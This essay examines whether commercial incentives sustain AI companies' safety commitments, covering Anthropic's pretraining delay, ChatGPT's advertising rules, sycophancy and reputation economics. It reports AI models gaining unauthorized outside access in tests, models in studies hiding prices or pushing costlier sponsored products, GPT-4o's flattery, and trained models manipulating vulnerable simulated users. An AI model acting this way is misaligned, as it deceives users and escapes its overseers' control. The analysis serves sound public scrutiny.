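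The rise in Anthropic's share price shows only that the announcement didn't set off a collapse, not that investors rewarded the delay. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) notes that the shares were already recovering from a low of $73.85 and had risen 24%, to $91.88, by the last close before the essay appeared. The next day's gain added roughly $260 billion to the company's value, many times any plausible cost of a six-week delay, so a loss of a few billion dollars would be impossible to see in the price.

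### Conviction, marketing, legal caution or necessity

Reassigning more than 100 engineers is hard to explain as publicity alone, because they could otherwise have worked on the next model. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, and a person who believes that has a strong reason to slow down. However, a company's public warnings about its product can attract attention to it. When Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected organizations because of its hacking abilities, Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt thought the decision was somewhere between "the greatest marketing hype ever" and appropriate caution.

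A company can also present an ordinary gap in its schedule as a sacrifice. One reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suspected that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that after a public statement like this, an employee would expose a fake pause. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic could find out by checking whether the company had planned and reserved computing power for a run in November.

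Anthropic may also have delayed at a time when it risked little of its lead by doing so. A third commenter pointed out that OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time to its own safety problems, and that Chinese companies seemed to be falling behind. A company can wait without losing much of its lead if its rivals are moving more slowly. The delay is therefore a weaker test of what Anthropic would do if a rival were about to overtake it, though its concern could still be sincere.

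Anthropic also had political and legal reasons for the delay. Amodei announced it in an essay proposing federal legislation, weeks before a new Congress meets, and a company is more persuasive when it already follows some of its own proposals. He also argued that AI companies should be liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care. A record of delaying models to improve security could help Anthropic show that it had taken such care. The same reasoning applies to OpenAI, which California later sued over its safeguards.

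Amodei said the delay was not a response to a safety incident or to any credible concern that one had occurred. Earlier in the year, however, Anthropic's models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests, after staff mistakenly gave them internet access. Those events may have changed what the company considered acceptable without directly causing the delay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that several of the company's safety decisions involved sacrifices but thinks other considerations, which the public couldn't see, sometimes left it little choice.

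He was summarizing an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a safety advocate. Calvin had listed Anthropic's huge computing deals, its heavy spending on automating AI research and its weakened pause commitment. Amodei answered by citing the Pentagon dispute, strict filters against biological weapons, a delayed release of Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. The two lists are compatible, because a company that expects enormous profits can afford to turn down many customers while still building more capable AI as fast as it can.

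Amodei also describes a commercial benefit of such sacrifices, which is that they help attract recruits. When new recruits say they chose Anthropic for a particular responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed in July, called for tools to slow AI development internationally. A company that slows down on its own may find it easier to keep such employees, which even an employer indifferent to safety would value.

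### How large the sacrifices were

The table gives rough figures for the revenue at stake in three cases.

| Sacrifice | Revenue at stake | How long it lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms | $200 million, plus lost sales to other agencies and contractors | Until one side gives way |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | $170 million to $330 million | About a month |
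| Anthropic's pretraining delay | $180 million to $2.7 billion per quarter | At least six weeks |

The figures for the last two are illustrative. OpenAI earned about $3.3 billion a month in the third quarter, and its range assumes that the shelved model would have raised revenue by 5% to 10% for a month. Anthropic's revenue grew about 47% in that quarter. Its higher figure assumes that the delay set all its growth back by six weeks, which would lower a quarter's revenue by about 16%. Its lower figure assumes a setback of only two and a half days, in line with the AI Futures Project's estimate for dangerous capabilities, which would lower revenue by about 1%.

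Giving up a line of business also tests a company differently from a delay, which ends and lets the company recover some of the sales. A line of business that would have earned $200 million in profit every year is worth $2 billion to a secure firm that values next year's dollar at 90 cents today. The company also has to keep refusing the business, since the customer may offer to return if the company drops its restriction.

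But military sales were a small part of Anthropic's business, and most of its revenue comes from new models. A long pause in developing them would be a much harder test of its commitment to safety than the Pentagon's terms or a six-week delay. Karnofsky thought that meeting Anthropic's old security requirements might have required a pause of years.

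## Whether the source of revenue matters: advertising, subscriptions and business customers

If Anthropic had sold mainly to armed forces, refusing the Pentagon's terms could have ruined it. Even a rich firm has the most to lose by upsetting the customers who bring in the most revenue, so who those customers are may affect which safeguards the firm keeps.

The table shows what to expect if firms simply followed the money.

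| Source of revenue | What brings in more money | Safeguards it supports | Safeguards it strains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advertising | More conversations, especially about things to buy | Keeping ads away from offensive or dangerous content | Impartial advice, privacy |
| Flat subscriptions | Customers who keep paying but cost little to serve | Limits on heavy use | Expensive checks on every message, resistance to flattery |
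| Payment by use | More requests and longer tasks | Checks whose cost the firm can add to its price | Refusals, bans, pauses for human approval |
| Business contracts | Renewals | Reliability, data security | Keeping records to detect misuse |

### Subscriptions, metered use and contracts

A firm that charges a flat fee wants customers to keep subscribing, but every message they send adds to its computing bill. If a subscriber pays $20 a month and each message costs the firm a cent, the firm earns $15 from someone who sends 500 messages a month and loses $10 on someone who sends 3,000. In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was losing money even on its $200-a-month plan because people used it much more than the company had expected. This gives firms that charge flat fees a financial reason to limit heavy use, and those limits may also help people who rely on a chatbot too much.

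But a safeguard that runs on every message raises the firm's costs without raising its revenue. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version of the company's filters against misuse added 23.7% to the computing needed to run a model. For the subscriber who sends 3,000 messages, that would turn a $10 loss into a loss of about $17. A firm that charges by the token can add the cost to its price, if its rivals' prices allow it. (Anthropic has since developed much cheaper filters.)

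Metered pricing makes refusals costly instead. The same filters raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, or about one request in 260. A person chatting with Claude can rephrase the question, but a company whose software sends a million requests a day would have about 3,800 extra failures daily. The company will press its supplier either to make the filter more accurate, which is good for everyone, or to block less. Metered pricing also favors agents that work for hours without stopping to ask a person for approval, since an agent uses no tokens while it waits.

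Business customers want reliability and data security. A long contract with minimum payments also lets an AI firm delay a model's release without immediately losing revenue. But business customers also write the standing instructions that a model follows inside their products. A travel company could tell its chatbot to favor the hotels that pay it the highest commission, and the AI firm would earn the same fee whether or not the advice was good for travelers.

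### How advertising came to ChatGPT

Altman resisted advertising for years. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* recounts that he called ads a "last resort" and found their combination with AI "uniquely unsettling". He said he liked that people paid for ChatGPT and that they knew advertisers hadn't influenced its answers. He later said Instagram's ads had changed his mind because he found them useful.

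On 2 December 2025, OpenAI declared a "code red" and postponed advertising, along with several other plans, to focus on improving ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*.

Six weeks later, on 16 January 2026, the company published five principles in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). *Mission alignment* means that advertising should help make AI more accessible. *Answer independence* means that ads do not influence what ChatGPT tells users. Under *conversation privacy*, the company promises to keep chats from advertisers and not to sell users' data to them. Under *choice and control*, it promises that users can turn off personalization and will always have some way to avoid ads. Under *long-term value*, it states, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT", and says that it puts users' trust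 and experience before revenue.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February, on the free version and the $8-a-month Go plan. It first charged about $60 per thousand times an ad appeared, but The Next Web reports that the price fell as low as $25 within ten weeks. OpenAI then let advertisers pay per click, with bids of $3 to $5. By 31 August, ChatGPT's advertising had reached a run rate of $1 billion, and campaigns priced by the click or aimed at results such as purchases made up the majority (OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026)).

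OpenAI announced on 21 October, in *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, that more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and that the ads would be available in 89 countries. The Information put the number of countries at 83 in *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

A billion dollars a year in advertising revenue is only about 2.5% of OpenAI's annualized third-quarter revenue. It comes to roughly a dollar for each of ChatGPT's weekly users, many of whom see no ads, whereas a Go subscriber pays $96 a year. OpenAI could probably drop advertising without much effect on its finances, so keeping the principles hasn't cost it much yet.

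OpenAI's plans suggest that this will change. The Next Web reported in April that OpenAI expected $2.5 billion from advertising in 2026 and $100 billion in 2030, which would be more than a quarter of the total revenue it later projected for 2030. Even if ads had earned as much every month since launch as they did in August, they would need to bring in about $485 million a month from September to December to reach the 2026 target, nearly six times August's level. Being that far behind gives OpenAI good reason to look for more places to put ads and better ways to get people to click on them.

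### What held and what changed

The table compares what OpenAI published in January and February with the rules in OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* as they stood in late October.

| | January and February 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Influence on answers | None | None |
| Time spent | OpenAI does not optimize for it | OpenAI does not optimize for it |
| Advertisers' access to chats | None | None, except messages a user sends them directly |
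| Who sees ads | Logged-in adults on Free and Go | Free and Go users, and some people who aren't logged in |
| Where ads appear | Below answers | Below answers and, in a test, while ChatGPT makes an image |
| Order of competing ads | Most relevant first | Relevance and advertisers' bids |
| Topics without ads | "health, mental health or politics" | "personal health, mental health, or politics" |

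The broad principles have survived, and most of the changes concern narrower rules. TechInformed reported that an early list of exclusions ruled out showing ads to logged-out users or after ChatGPT had generated an image. By May, Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’* reported that American advertisers could reach logged-out users. OpenAI had called the first version a test and said it would refine how ads appeared, so extending the ads didn't break a promise.

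Some of these changes still weaken a protection. OpenAI uses the age on an account and its own prediction of the user's age to keep ads away from children, but logged-out users have no account to check. It shows them only ads suitable for all ages, which protects children from ads for mature products but not from other ads. US Senator Edward Markey has introduced a bill that would ban chatbot advertising to minors, so OpenAI could no longer decide this for itself.

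The added word "personal" may also matter. A user who describes chest pains is having a personal health conversation, but a general question about vitamins might not count as one. OpenAI now accepts some health and financial advertisers that meet its criteria, so it has customers who would like their ads to appear beside such a question.

OpenAI has changed how it ranks ads, and advertisers' bids now affect which ad a ChatGPT user sees. In February it said it would show the most relevant ad first. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics* now describes a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". In the usual form of such an auction, the seller multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up. For example, if a cookware shop bids $5 a click with a relevance score of 0.5 and a grocery service bids $3 with a score of 0.9, their weighted bids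 are 2.5 and 2.7, so the grocery service wins and pays about $2.78. If the shop raises its bid to $6, its weighted bid rises to 3.0 and it wins, even though its ad is less relevant. Relevance still counts for a lot, and Google and other companies have long sold search ads in a similar way.

Advertisers also have more ways to target users. In April, The Next Web described OpenAI's targeting as matching ads to the topic of a conversation. By August, OpenAI was offering "custom audiences", which in online advertising usually means lists of people an advertiser already knows. It also offered software that records whether a person who clicked an ad went on to buy. OpenAI says advertisers receive only aggregated results and never see chats. Its privacy principle restricts what advertisers can learn but does not address how much OpenAI can learn from them.

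The next ad formats may bring advertising closer to the conversation. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, AI agents that users can talk to after clicking a business's ad. According to a Korean news report, 최's *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* (2026), OpenAI says it labels these conversations as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers. But because the sales talk would come from an AI agent inside the same app, users would find it harder to keep in mind that it is advertising than they do with an ad in a box at the bottom of the screen.

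### What outsiders can't check

Users can see whether an ad is labeled, but it is much harder for them to tell whether advertising has affected an answer, because they see only the answer they got. OpenAI says its ads run on systems separate from the chat model. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI details how ads will work in ChatGPT* reports the same claim from Assad Awan, an OpenAI executive. If that is true, advertisers can't insert text into ChatGPT's answers.

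Separate systems don't stop OpenAI from training the chat model toward goals that happen to increase advertising revenue. For example, a model that ended its recipes by offering to plan the week's shopping would create more conversations in which a grocery ad is relevant, even though no ad had influenced an answer in the ordinary sense. The promise about time spent wouldn't rule this out, since a firm can aim for more conversations or daily users without aiming for more minutes. There is no public evidence that OpenAI trains ChatGPT this way, but only its staff could say what the company rewards in training.

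Outsiders could look for cruder forms of influence. OpenAI introduced ads country by country, so a researcher could have asked ChatGPT the same shopping questions in many countries and checked whether it began to recommend advertisers more often where ads had just launched. The researcher would need to ask each question many times, because the model's replies vary and OpenAI updates it often. This comparison would not detect a change that OpenAI made to the model everywhere at once.

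In a March update to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that few people dismissed the ads, but it gave no figures and didn't say how it measured trust. The Next Web cites an Ipsos survey in which nearly two thirds of American adults said that ads in AI search results would make them trust the results less. Both findings can be true, because people often say they dislike advertising and then keep using the product. A boycott called QuitGPT had more than 200,000 sign-ups by April, about 0.02% of the billion people who used ChatGPT each week in August.

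### Hitzig's argument and OpenAI's reply

Zoë Hitzig, the OpenAI researcher who resigned as the ads went live, wrote in an essay for *The New York Times* that advertising was not in itself unethical. She expected the first version to follow the company's principles but worried about later ones. She thought OpenAI was building a business that would give it strong incentives to override its own rules, as she believed Facebook had done.

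She also thought ChatGPT made this temptation unusually dangerous. People have told it about their illnesses, marriages and beliefs, partly because they thought they were talking to something with no hidden purpose. She called the result "an archive of human candor that has no precedent". To choose a relevant ad, OpenAI's systems have to analyze what a user is discussing, even though the advertiser never sees it. A company that can use years of such conversations to predict what a person wants and fears could learn to influence that person in ways neither fully understands.

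OpenAI's conduct since February fits her argument but doesn't prove it. The company has kept its main principles while loosening the rules beneath them, which is roughly what she predicted for the early period. Her main prediction is about what OpenAI will do when advertising provides a large share of its revenue.

OpenAI answers that advertising lets people use good AI without paying for it. Altman said that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people", while OpenAI has to reach "billions of people who can't pay for subscriptions". Chris Lehane, who runs the company's global affairs, also defended ads as a way to widen access. Claude has a free version too, so Altman overstated the contrast, but free use costs money to provide, and ChatGPT has far more free use. OpenAI also lets free users turn off ads if they accept fewer messages and give up tools such as image generation. That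 option makes the trade unusually explicit, but people who can't afford a subscription get less help if they choose privacy.

Hitzig proposed other ways to keep access broad, such as having businesses that profit from AI subsidize everyone else, or giving independent bodies real power over how a company uses conversations. The second proposal is close to the view that commitments need an enforcer. It would allow advertising but prevent OpenAI from changing the rules on its own.

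### Anthropic's promise to stay free of ads

Anthropic took the opposite position just before ChatGPT's ads began. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), it pledged that users would not see sponsored links beside their conversations with Claude, that advertisers would not influence Claude's answers, and that Claude would not mention other companies' products for payment when the user hadn't asked. The company explained in *Claude is a space to think* (2026) that even clearly separate ads would tempt it to maximize how long people use Claude and how often they return.

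Anthropic's promise is stricter than OpenAI's and much easier to check, since a single sponsored link would break it. But Anthropic gives up little by keeping it, because most of its revenue comes from businesses. Even if it earned as much from ads as ChatGPT does, that $1 billion would be less than 1.5% of its annualized third-quarter revenue.

The promise has also helped Anthropic sell its product. During the Super Bowl in February, it ran commercials with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." The Next Web reports that Claude's daily users then rose by 11% and the app reached seventh place in the App Store. A firm that didn't care about users' privacy might have made the same promise for the publicity.

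Anthropic also left itself room to change its decision, writing that it would be transparent about its reasons if it ever needed to do so. The pledge concerns Claude's own conversations, so it would not obviously stop a business like the travel company above from building a biased chatbot on Claude.

The AI search company Perplexity is slightly better evidence that trust can outweigh advertising revenue. It tested sponsored questions in 2024 and 2025, then gave up advertising, saying it was concerned about users' trust. Google, by contrast, shows ads above, below and, in some countries, within its AI-written search summaries.

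### Experiments with advertising in answers

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a firm removes the separation between ads and answers. They drew on linguistics and advertising regulation to list the ways a company's interests could distort a chatbot's help, then put models in situations where the company and the user wanted different things. In one, a sponsored product costs almost twice as much as one that would serve the user equally well. In another, the user is already trying to buy something, and the model can interrupt with a sponsored alternative.

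Most of the models put the company first in many of these situations. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored product, which cost nearly twice as much, 83% of the time. GPT-5.1 interrupted purchases with sponsored options 94% of the time, and Qwen 3 Next hid prices in 24% of comparisons that were unfavorable to the sponsor. Wu and colleagues probably chose these figures because they are striking, so they aren't typical of all models and situations. The companies have since released newer models.

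The models' behavior also changed with how much they reasoned and how rich the user seemed. Intelligibberish's *Your AI Chatbot Would Rather Sell You Something Than Help You* (2026), a blog post about the study, reports that it tested 23 models and that they treated richer users better. If that pattern holds in real products, it is especially worrying because ads appear on the free and cheap plans.

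ChatGPT's ads don't work this way, so the study doesn't show that OpenAI has broken its promise of answer independence. The study does show why that promise matters, because training a model to help its user does not seem to make it refuse when the company deploying it wants something else. In that case, only the company's policy protects the user.

To test whether users would notice ads in a chatbot's answers, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and ran on OpenAI's models. Their system assigned each conversation to one of 576 topics and inferred the user's interests, demographics and personality from the chat. It then picked one of ten products for that topic and prompted the model to work the product into its answer. The 179 participants used a version with no ads, unlabeled ads or ads disclosed by a label.

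Even with a label, 49% of participants noticed no ads. Each group had only about 60 people, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 62%, but either way the label failed for a large number of people. Many noticed that the chatbot had mentioned a product but didn't think of it as advertising. Some who became curious asked the chatbot about the ads instead of clicking on the disclosure.

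Participants found answers with unlabeled ads more credible and helpful than answers without ads. When the ads were labeled, they found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive, and those who learned about the ads called the idea manipulative. Including ads in the answers lowered the models' scores on some standard tests by only about 2%, so users wouldn't have detected the ads from a drop in quality.

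These results are a problem for the view that the market rewards trustworthy firms. In the reputation model described earlier, a firm keeps a safeguard because customers may find out if it is removed. Here, customers preferred the chatbot that concealed its advertising to the one that disclosed it. Laws against deceptive advertising can require a label, but a label only partly corrects the problem when half the users overlook it.

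### How advertising can pay for better service

Advertising could also leave some users better off. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models a single company that chooses the quality, price and number of ads for each of its plans. In the model, better answers take more computing but make ads more valuable, for instance because the system understands what the user wants to buy. Ads make the service less useful, either by distorting advice or by making users reluctant to share information.

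Each user has a value *θ* between 0 and 1, which is how much the user would pay for an extra unit of quality. The company can't see it. If it improves the cheap plan, some people on expensive plans will be tempted to switch down, and it has to cut their prices to keep them. The value of serving a user, after subtracting those price cuts, is

*v*(*θ*) = *θ* − [1 − *F*(*θ*)]/*f*(*θ*),

where *F*(*θ*) is the share of users with a value below *θ* and *f*(*θ*) is how densely users are spread at that point.

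Suppose users' values *θ* are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then *v*(*θ*) is 2*θ* − 1, which is negative for the lower half of users. A user with a value of 0.4 would pay 0.4 for a unit of quality, but providing it would cost the company 0.6 in price cuts for others, a net loss of 0.2. A company that relied only on subscriptions would offer this user nothing useful. Suppose instead that ads earn the company 0.3 per unit of quality and make the service 30% less useful. The loss shrinks to 0.14 because fewer people would switch down to the weaker plan. With the ad revenue, the company comes out 0.16 ahead before paying for computing, so it has a reason to serve this user.

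The result supports OpenAI's argument about access, but in the model, some people who see the most ads gain while subscribers who see few or none lose. For example, a subscriber might value an ad-free plan at $30 a month and a middle plan at $15. If the middle plan costs $8, it would leave her $7 better off, so the company can charge at most $23 for the ad-free plan. If ads reduce the middle plan's value to her to $12, the company can charge $26 for the same ad-free service.

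Ji and colleagues also found that a moderate limit on advertising can be better for consumers than either a ban or no limit. A ban removes revenue that pays for the service, and unlimited ads make the service worse. Cheaper computing can lead a company to show each user fewer ads but earn more from advertising overall, because each ad appears beside a better answer. Falling computing costs therefore won't necessarily make OpenAI less dependent on advertisers.

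The model assumes that users know how much the ads harm their service and choose a plan accordingly. This is reasonable for a labeled box below an answer, which users can see and find annoying, but much less so for ads inside answers, which half the participants in Tang and colleagues' labeled group missed. Separation between ads and answers therefore makes the favorable result believable. The model also includes only one company, whereas ChatGPT's users can switch to Claude or Gemini if a plan becomes too poor.

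### Flattery without advertising

ChatGPT had no ads in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The model praised poor ideas, encouraged users' anger and supported impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI explained the cause in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It rewards a model's answers in training with a score that combines several signals, and for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal favored flattery and weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

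Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI released the update, later called that the wrong decision, and said it would treat such problems as reasons to block a launch.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, adds a commercial motive. It reported that people who tried the new version were more likely to return to ChatGPT every day. It also described an October 2025 message in which the head of ChatGPT warned staff of intense competition and pointed to a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI had that goal before it sold any ads, and the later promise about time spent would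 not have ruled it out.

Paying customers sometimes ask for a model that flatters them. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less effusive GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a companion. Within days the company restored the old model for subscribers, and it kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT until February 2026. Some users had good reasons to prefer GPT-4o, such as its writing style. Still, subscription revenue gave OpenAI a reason to keep selling the model, even though the company had publicly expressed regret about its tendency to flatter users.

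*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this preference is widespread. In the study, 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating others. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives, a flattering model left people more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

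Average satisfaction can also hide serious harm to a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognize and manipulate them while behaving well toward almost everyone else. A company that looked only at overall ratings would think the product was successful. The simulated users were simpler than real people, but for a chatbot with a billion weekly users, 2% would be 20 million people.

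A firm probably has less incentive to make its model flatter customers who can check the results. A software company soon finds out if its coding assistant praises a program that doesn't run, and it has no reason to pay for the praise. A person who asks whether to leave a job or a marriage may never learn that the advice was bad. Business revenue therefore gives a firm better incentives than advertising or consumer subscriptions for many tasks, but it doesn't stop the same firm from offering a flattering model to everyone else. If OpenAI trains one model for free users, subscribers and businesses, a change it makes to please one group can affect all of them.

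## Whether commitments outlast the winning of public trust

A promise helps a firm most while customers are still deciding whether to trust it. OpenAI published its advertising principles before it showed any ads, and Anthropic released the first safety framework six months after it released Claude. Once people trust a firm, it has more to lose by breaking its word. But people also forgive a firm they trust, and those who depend on its product may stay whatever it does.

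### What one incident costs a trusted firm

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief given new evidence, shows how forgiveness works. Suppose every firm is either committed to safety or an opportunist that behaves well only when that is profitable. In any year, a committed firm has a 10% chance of a safety incident and an opportunist a 30% chance.

If people are 50% sure that a firm is committed, they can treat it as one of 200 similar firms, of which 100 are committed and 100 are opportunists. In a typical year, 10 of the committed firms and 30 of the opportunists have an incident. Only 10 of those 40 firms are committed, so after an incident people should be 25% sure. If they start out 95% sure, 190 of the 200 firms are committed. At the same rates, 19 of the committed firms and 3 of the 10 opportunists have an incident, so people should still be about 86% sure (19 of 22).

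| Confidence before the incident | Confidence after it | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 2% | 3 points |
| 50% | 25% | 25 points |
| 95% | 86% | 9 points |
| 99% | 97% | 2 points |

If each point of confidence earns a firm $1 million a year, the incident costs the trusted firm about $9 million a year and the doubtful one $25 million, even though the trusted firm has nearly twice as much to lose. It is reasonable for people to forgive the trusted firm, because its good record is evidence that it was unlucky. But a second incident in the following year would lower their confidence to 68%, and a third to 41%.

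Clearer evidence reduces confidence in a trusted firm more than in a doubtful one. Suppose a leaked memo proves that executives hid a failed safety test, and that such a memo is 30 times as likely to come from an opportunist as from a committed firm. Confidence that the firm is committed then falls by 56 points for the trusted firm, from 95% to 39%, and by 47 points for the doubtful one, from 50% to 3%. Having more trust to lose therefore protects a commitment mainly when a breach would leave clear proof. If outsiders see only incidents that could have been bad luck, a trusted firm loses less trust by cutting corners than a doubtful firm does.

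### Why reputations fade and what renews them

Mailath (2007), in *Reputation Effects*, explains the longer-run problem using the example of a firm, such as a restaurant, that can work hard or slack off, and customers who choose between its expensive and cheap meals. When a customer buys the expensive meal, the restaurant earns 2 if it works hard and 3 if it slacks off. If customers expect it to slack off, they buy the cheap meal and it earns 1. They can't see how hard the restaurant worked, only whether the meal was good, which is more likely, though not certain, if it worked hard.

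Customers also think there is a small chance that this restaurant is the kind that always works hard. An ordinary restaurant can profit by imitating that kind, earning close to 2 on average if it is patient enough. So far, this supports the view that the market rewards good conduct.

But Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that a restaurant can't imitate a hard-working one forever. Once customers are almost sure that the restaurant always works hard, one bad meal hardly changes their minds, so it can lapse occasionally with little harm to its reputation. Over many meals, though, the lapses add up, and customers eventually learn what kind of restaurant it is. If they could watch the kitchen, a single lapse would expose it, and the restaurant could keep its reputation permanently by never lapsing.

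The theorem describes what happens eventually but not how soon, so a reputation might last longer than anyone needs it to. Still, AI firms fit its main assumption well, because customers see a model's answers but not how the firm trained the model, which tests the firm skipped or how hard its staff looked for dangerous abilities.

Cripps and his coauthors concluded that reputations can last if something keeps renewing people's doubts about what kind of firm they are dealing with. Mailath and Samuelson's *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (2001) studies a market where this happens because firms sometimes leave and newcomers compete to take over their names. Only "competent" firms, not "inept" ones, can choose to make an effort. Because customers never know for certain which kind now owns a name, competent firms keep working hard to set themselves apart.

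A competent newcomer is most likely to buy an average reputation, which it can improve, while an inept one may buy an excellent reputation and let it decline. Part of the reason, as the table above suggests, is that people change their minds most about a firm they are unsure of.

Some lasting public doubt about an AI company's promises is good for safety. When the company replaces its chief executive, sells shares to the public or gets a new controlling owner, people have good reason to ask again whether it will keep its promises, and their doubt gives it more reason to show that it will. The new people in charge may also have wanted control so that they could profit at the expense of the company's good reputation.

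### Facebook before and after it beat its rivals

*The Antitrust Case Against Facebook* (Srinivasan, 2019) describes how Facebook made a privacy promise while it was competing for users and abandoned it after winning them. When Facebook started in 2004, MySpace was much larger, but parents and journalists thought MySpace was unsafe because anyone could join and look at other people's profiles. Facebook admitted only people with a university email address, and its first privacy policy said, "We do not and will not use cookies to collect private information". Companies can use cookies, which are small files that websites store on visitors' computers, to follow people from site to site.

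Facebook first tried to go back on this commitment in November 2007, when MySpace still had about twice as many users. It launched Beacon, an advertising product that recorded what people did on other companies' websites. An executive said Facebook received no data about purchases that users had declined to share. Within hours, a security researcher showed that it did receive this data. About 50,000 people signed a petition, some of Facebook's partners withdrew, and Mark Zuckerberg apologized within a month. Facebook later shut Beacon down.

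In 2009 Facebook promised that users could vote on changes to its privacy policy. By late 2012 it had more than a billion users and had sold shares to the public, and it proposed to abolish the votes. About 589,000 users voted, 88% of them against its proposals. But the result was binding only if 30% of all users, at least 300 million people, took part, so Facebook went ahead. In June 2014 it announced that it would use the code behind its Like buttons, which millions of other websites had installed, to track people and target ads at them. For years it had told the public that it didn't use the buttons for this.

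Srinivasan argues that competition had enforced the promise and that Facebook could drop it once users had nowhere else to go. Facebook tried much the same thing in 2007 and 2014, and had to retreat only the first time. It kept growing even though its users weren't content. In 2018 it scored 67 out of 100 on a customer satisfaction index, below almost every American airline.

The main objection is that much else changed between 2007 and 2014. Facebook's stock market listing, for example, gave it shareholders who wanted more advertising revenue. The timing isn't perfect, either. Srinivasan treats the closure of Google's social network, Orkut, as completing Facebook's victory, but the report she cites for it appeared 18 days after Facebook announced the tracking.

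Privacy may also have mattered less to users than she believes. She grants that Facebook's design, its real-name policy and its launch at colleges helped it win. A 2005 study she cites found that only 1.2% of more than 4,000 students on Facebook had changed their privacy settings. She takes this as evidence that people rarely change defaults, but it could also mean that most of the students didn't mind them.

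This history suggests that competition protected the promise more than trust did. Facebook broke the promise in 2007, while it was still trying to win people over, and kept Beacon only until the reaction threatened its growth.

### Google and advertising-funded search

Before founding Google, Stanford graduate students Sergey Brin and Larry Page wrote in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998) that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". Google began selling search ads in 2000. Before its stock market listing in 2004, the founders told investors that the company did not accept payment for its search results.

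As far as outsiders can tell, Google has kept that promise for its ordinary results, but it has loosened the protections around them. In 2012 it began charging sellers to appear in its product search, which had been free, though it brought back free listings in 2020. In 2013 it started to remove the colored background that distinguished ads from other results. The European Commission fined it €2.42 billion in 2017 for favoring its own shopping service over competitors', and the EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024. OpenAI has followed a similar course in its first year of advertising, keeping its broad principle while loosening the narrower rules.

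In August 2024 a US federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He cited an internal study from 2020 in which Google found that it would not lose search revenue even if it made its results significantly worse.

However, Google's knowledge that it could get away with worse results doesn't prove that it chose to provide them. People may also have stayed because its results were still better than anyone else's. The case is better evidence about locked-in customers than about broken promises, because Google's later use of advertising broke no commitment to the public. The 1998 paper criticized other companies' business model but didn't promise that Google would avoid it.

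### The chemical industry's code

Chemical companies faced a different problem, because the public distrusted them as a group. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a program that every member had to adopt. Jennifer Nash notes that trade associations have imposed such codes only in industries that the public thinks are unsafe, untrustworthy or unable to control themselves.

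Responsible Care had more than 100 recommended practices, but it let each company set its own pollution targets. Companies assessed their own progress, and nobody outside had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but it had not done so by the time of the first large study.

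*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 chemical facilities between 1987 and 1996. It weighted chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program. The study found no evidence that membership made companies improve faster.

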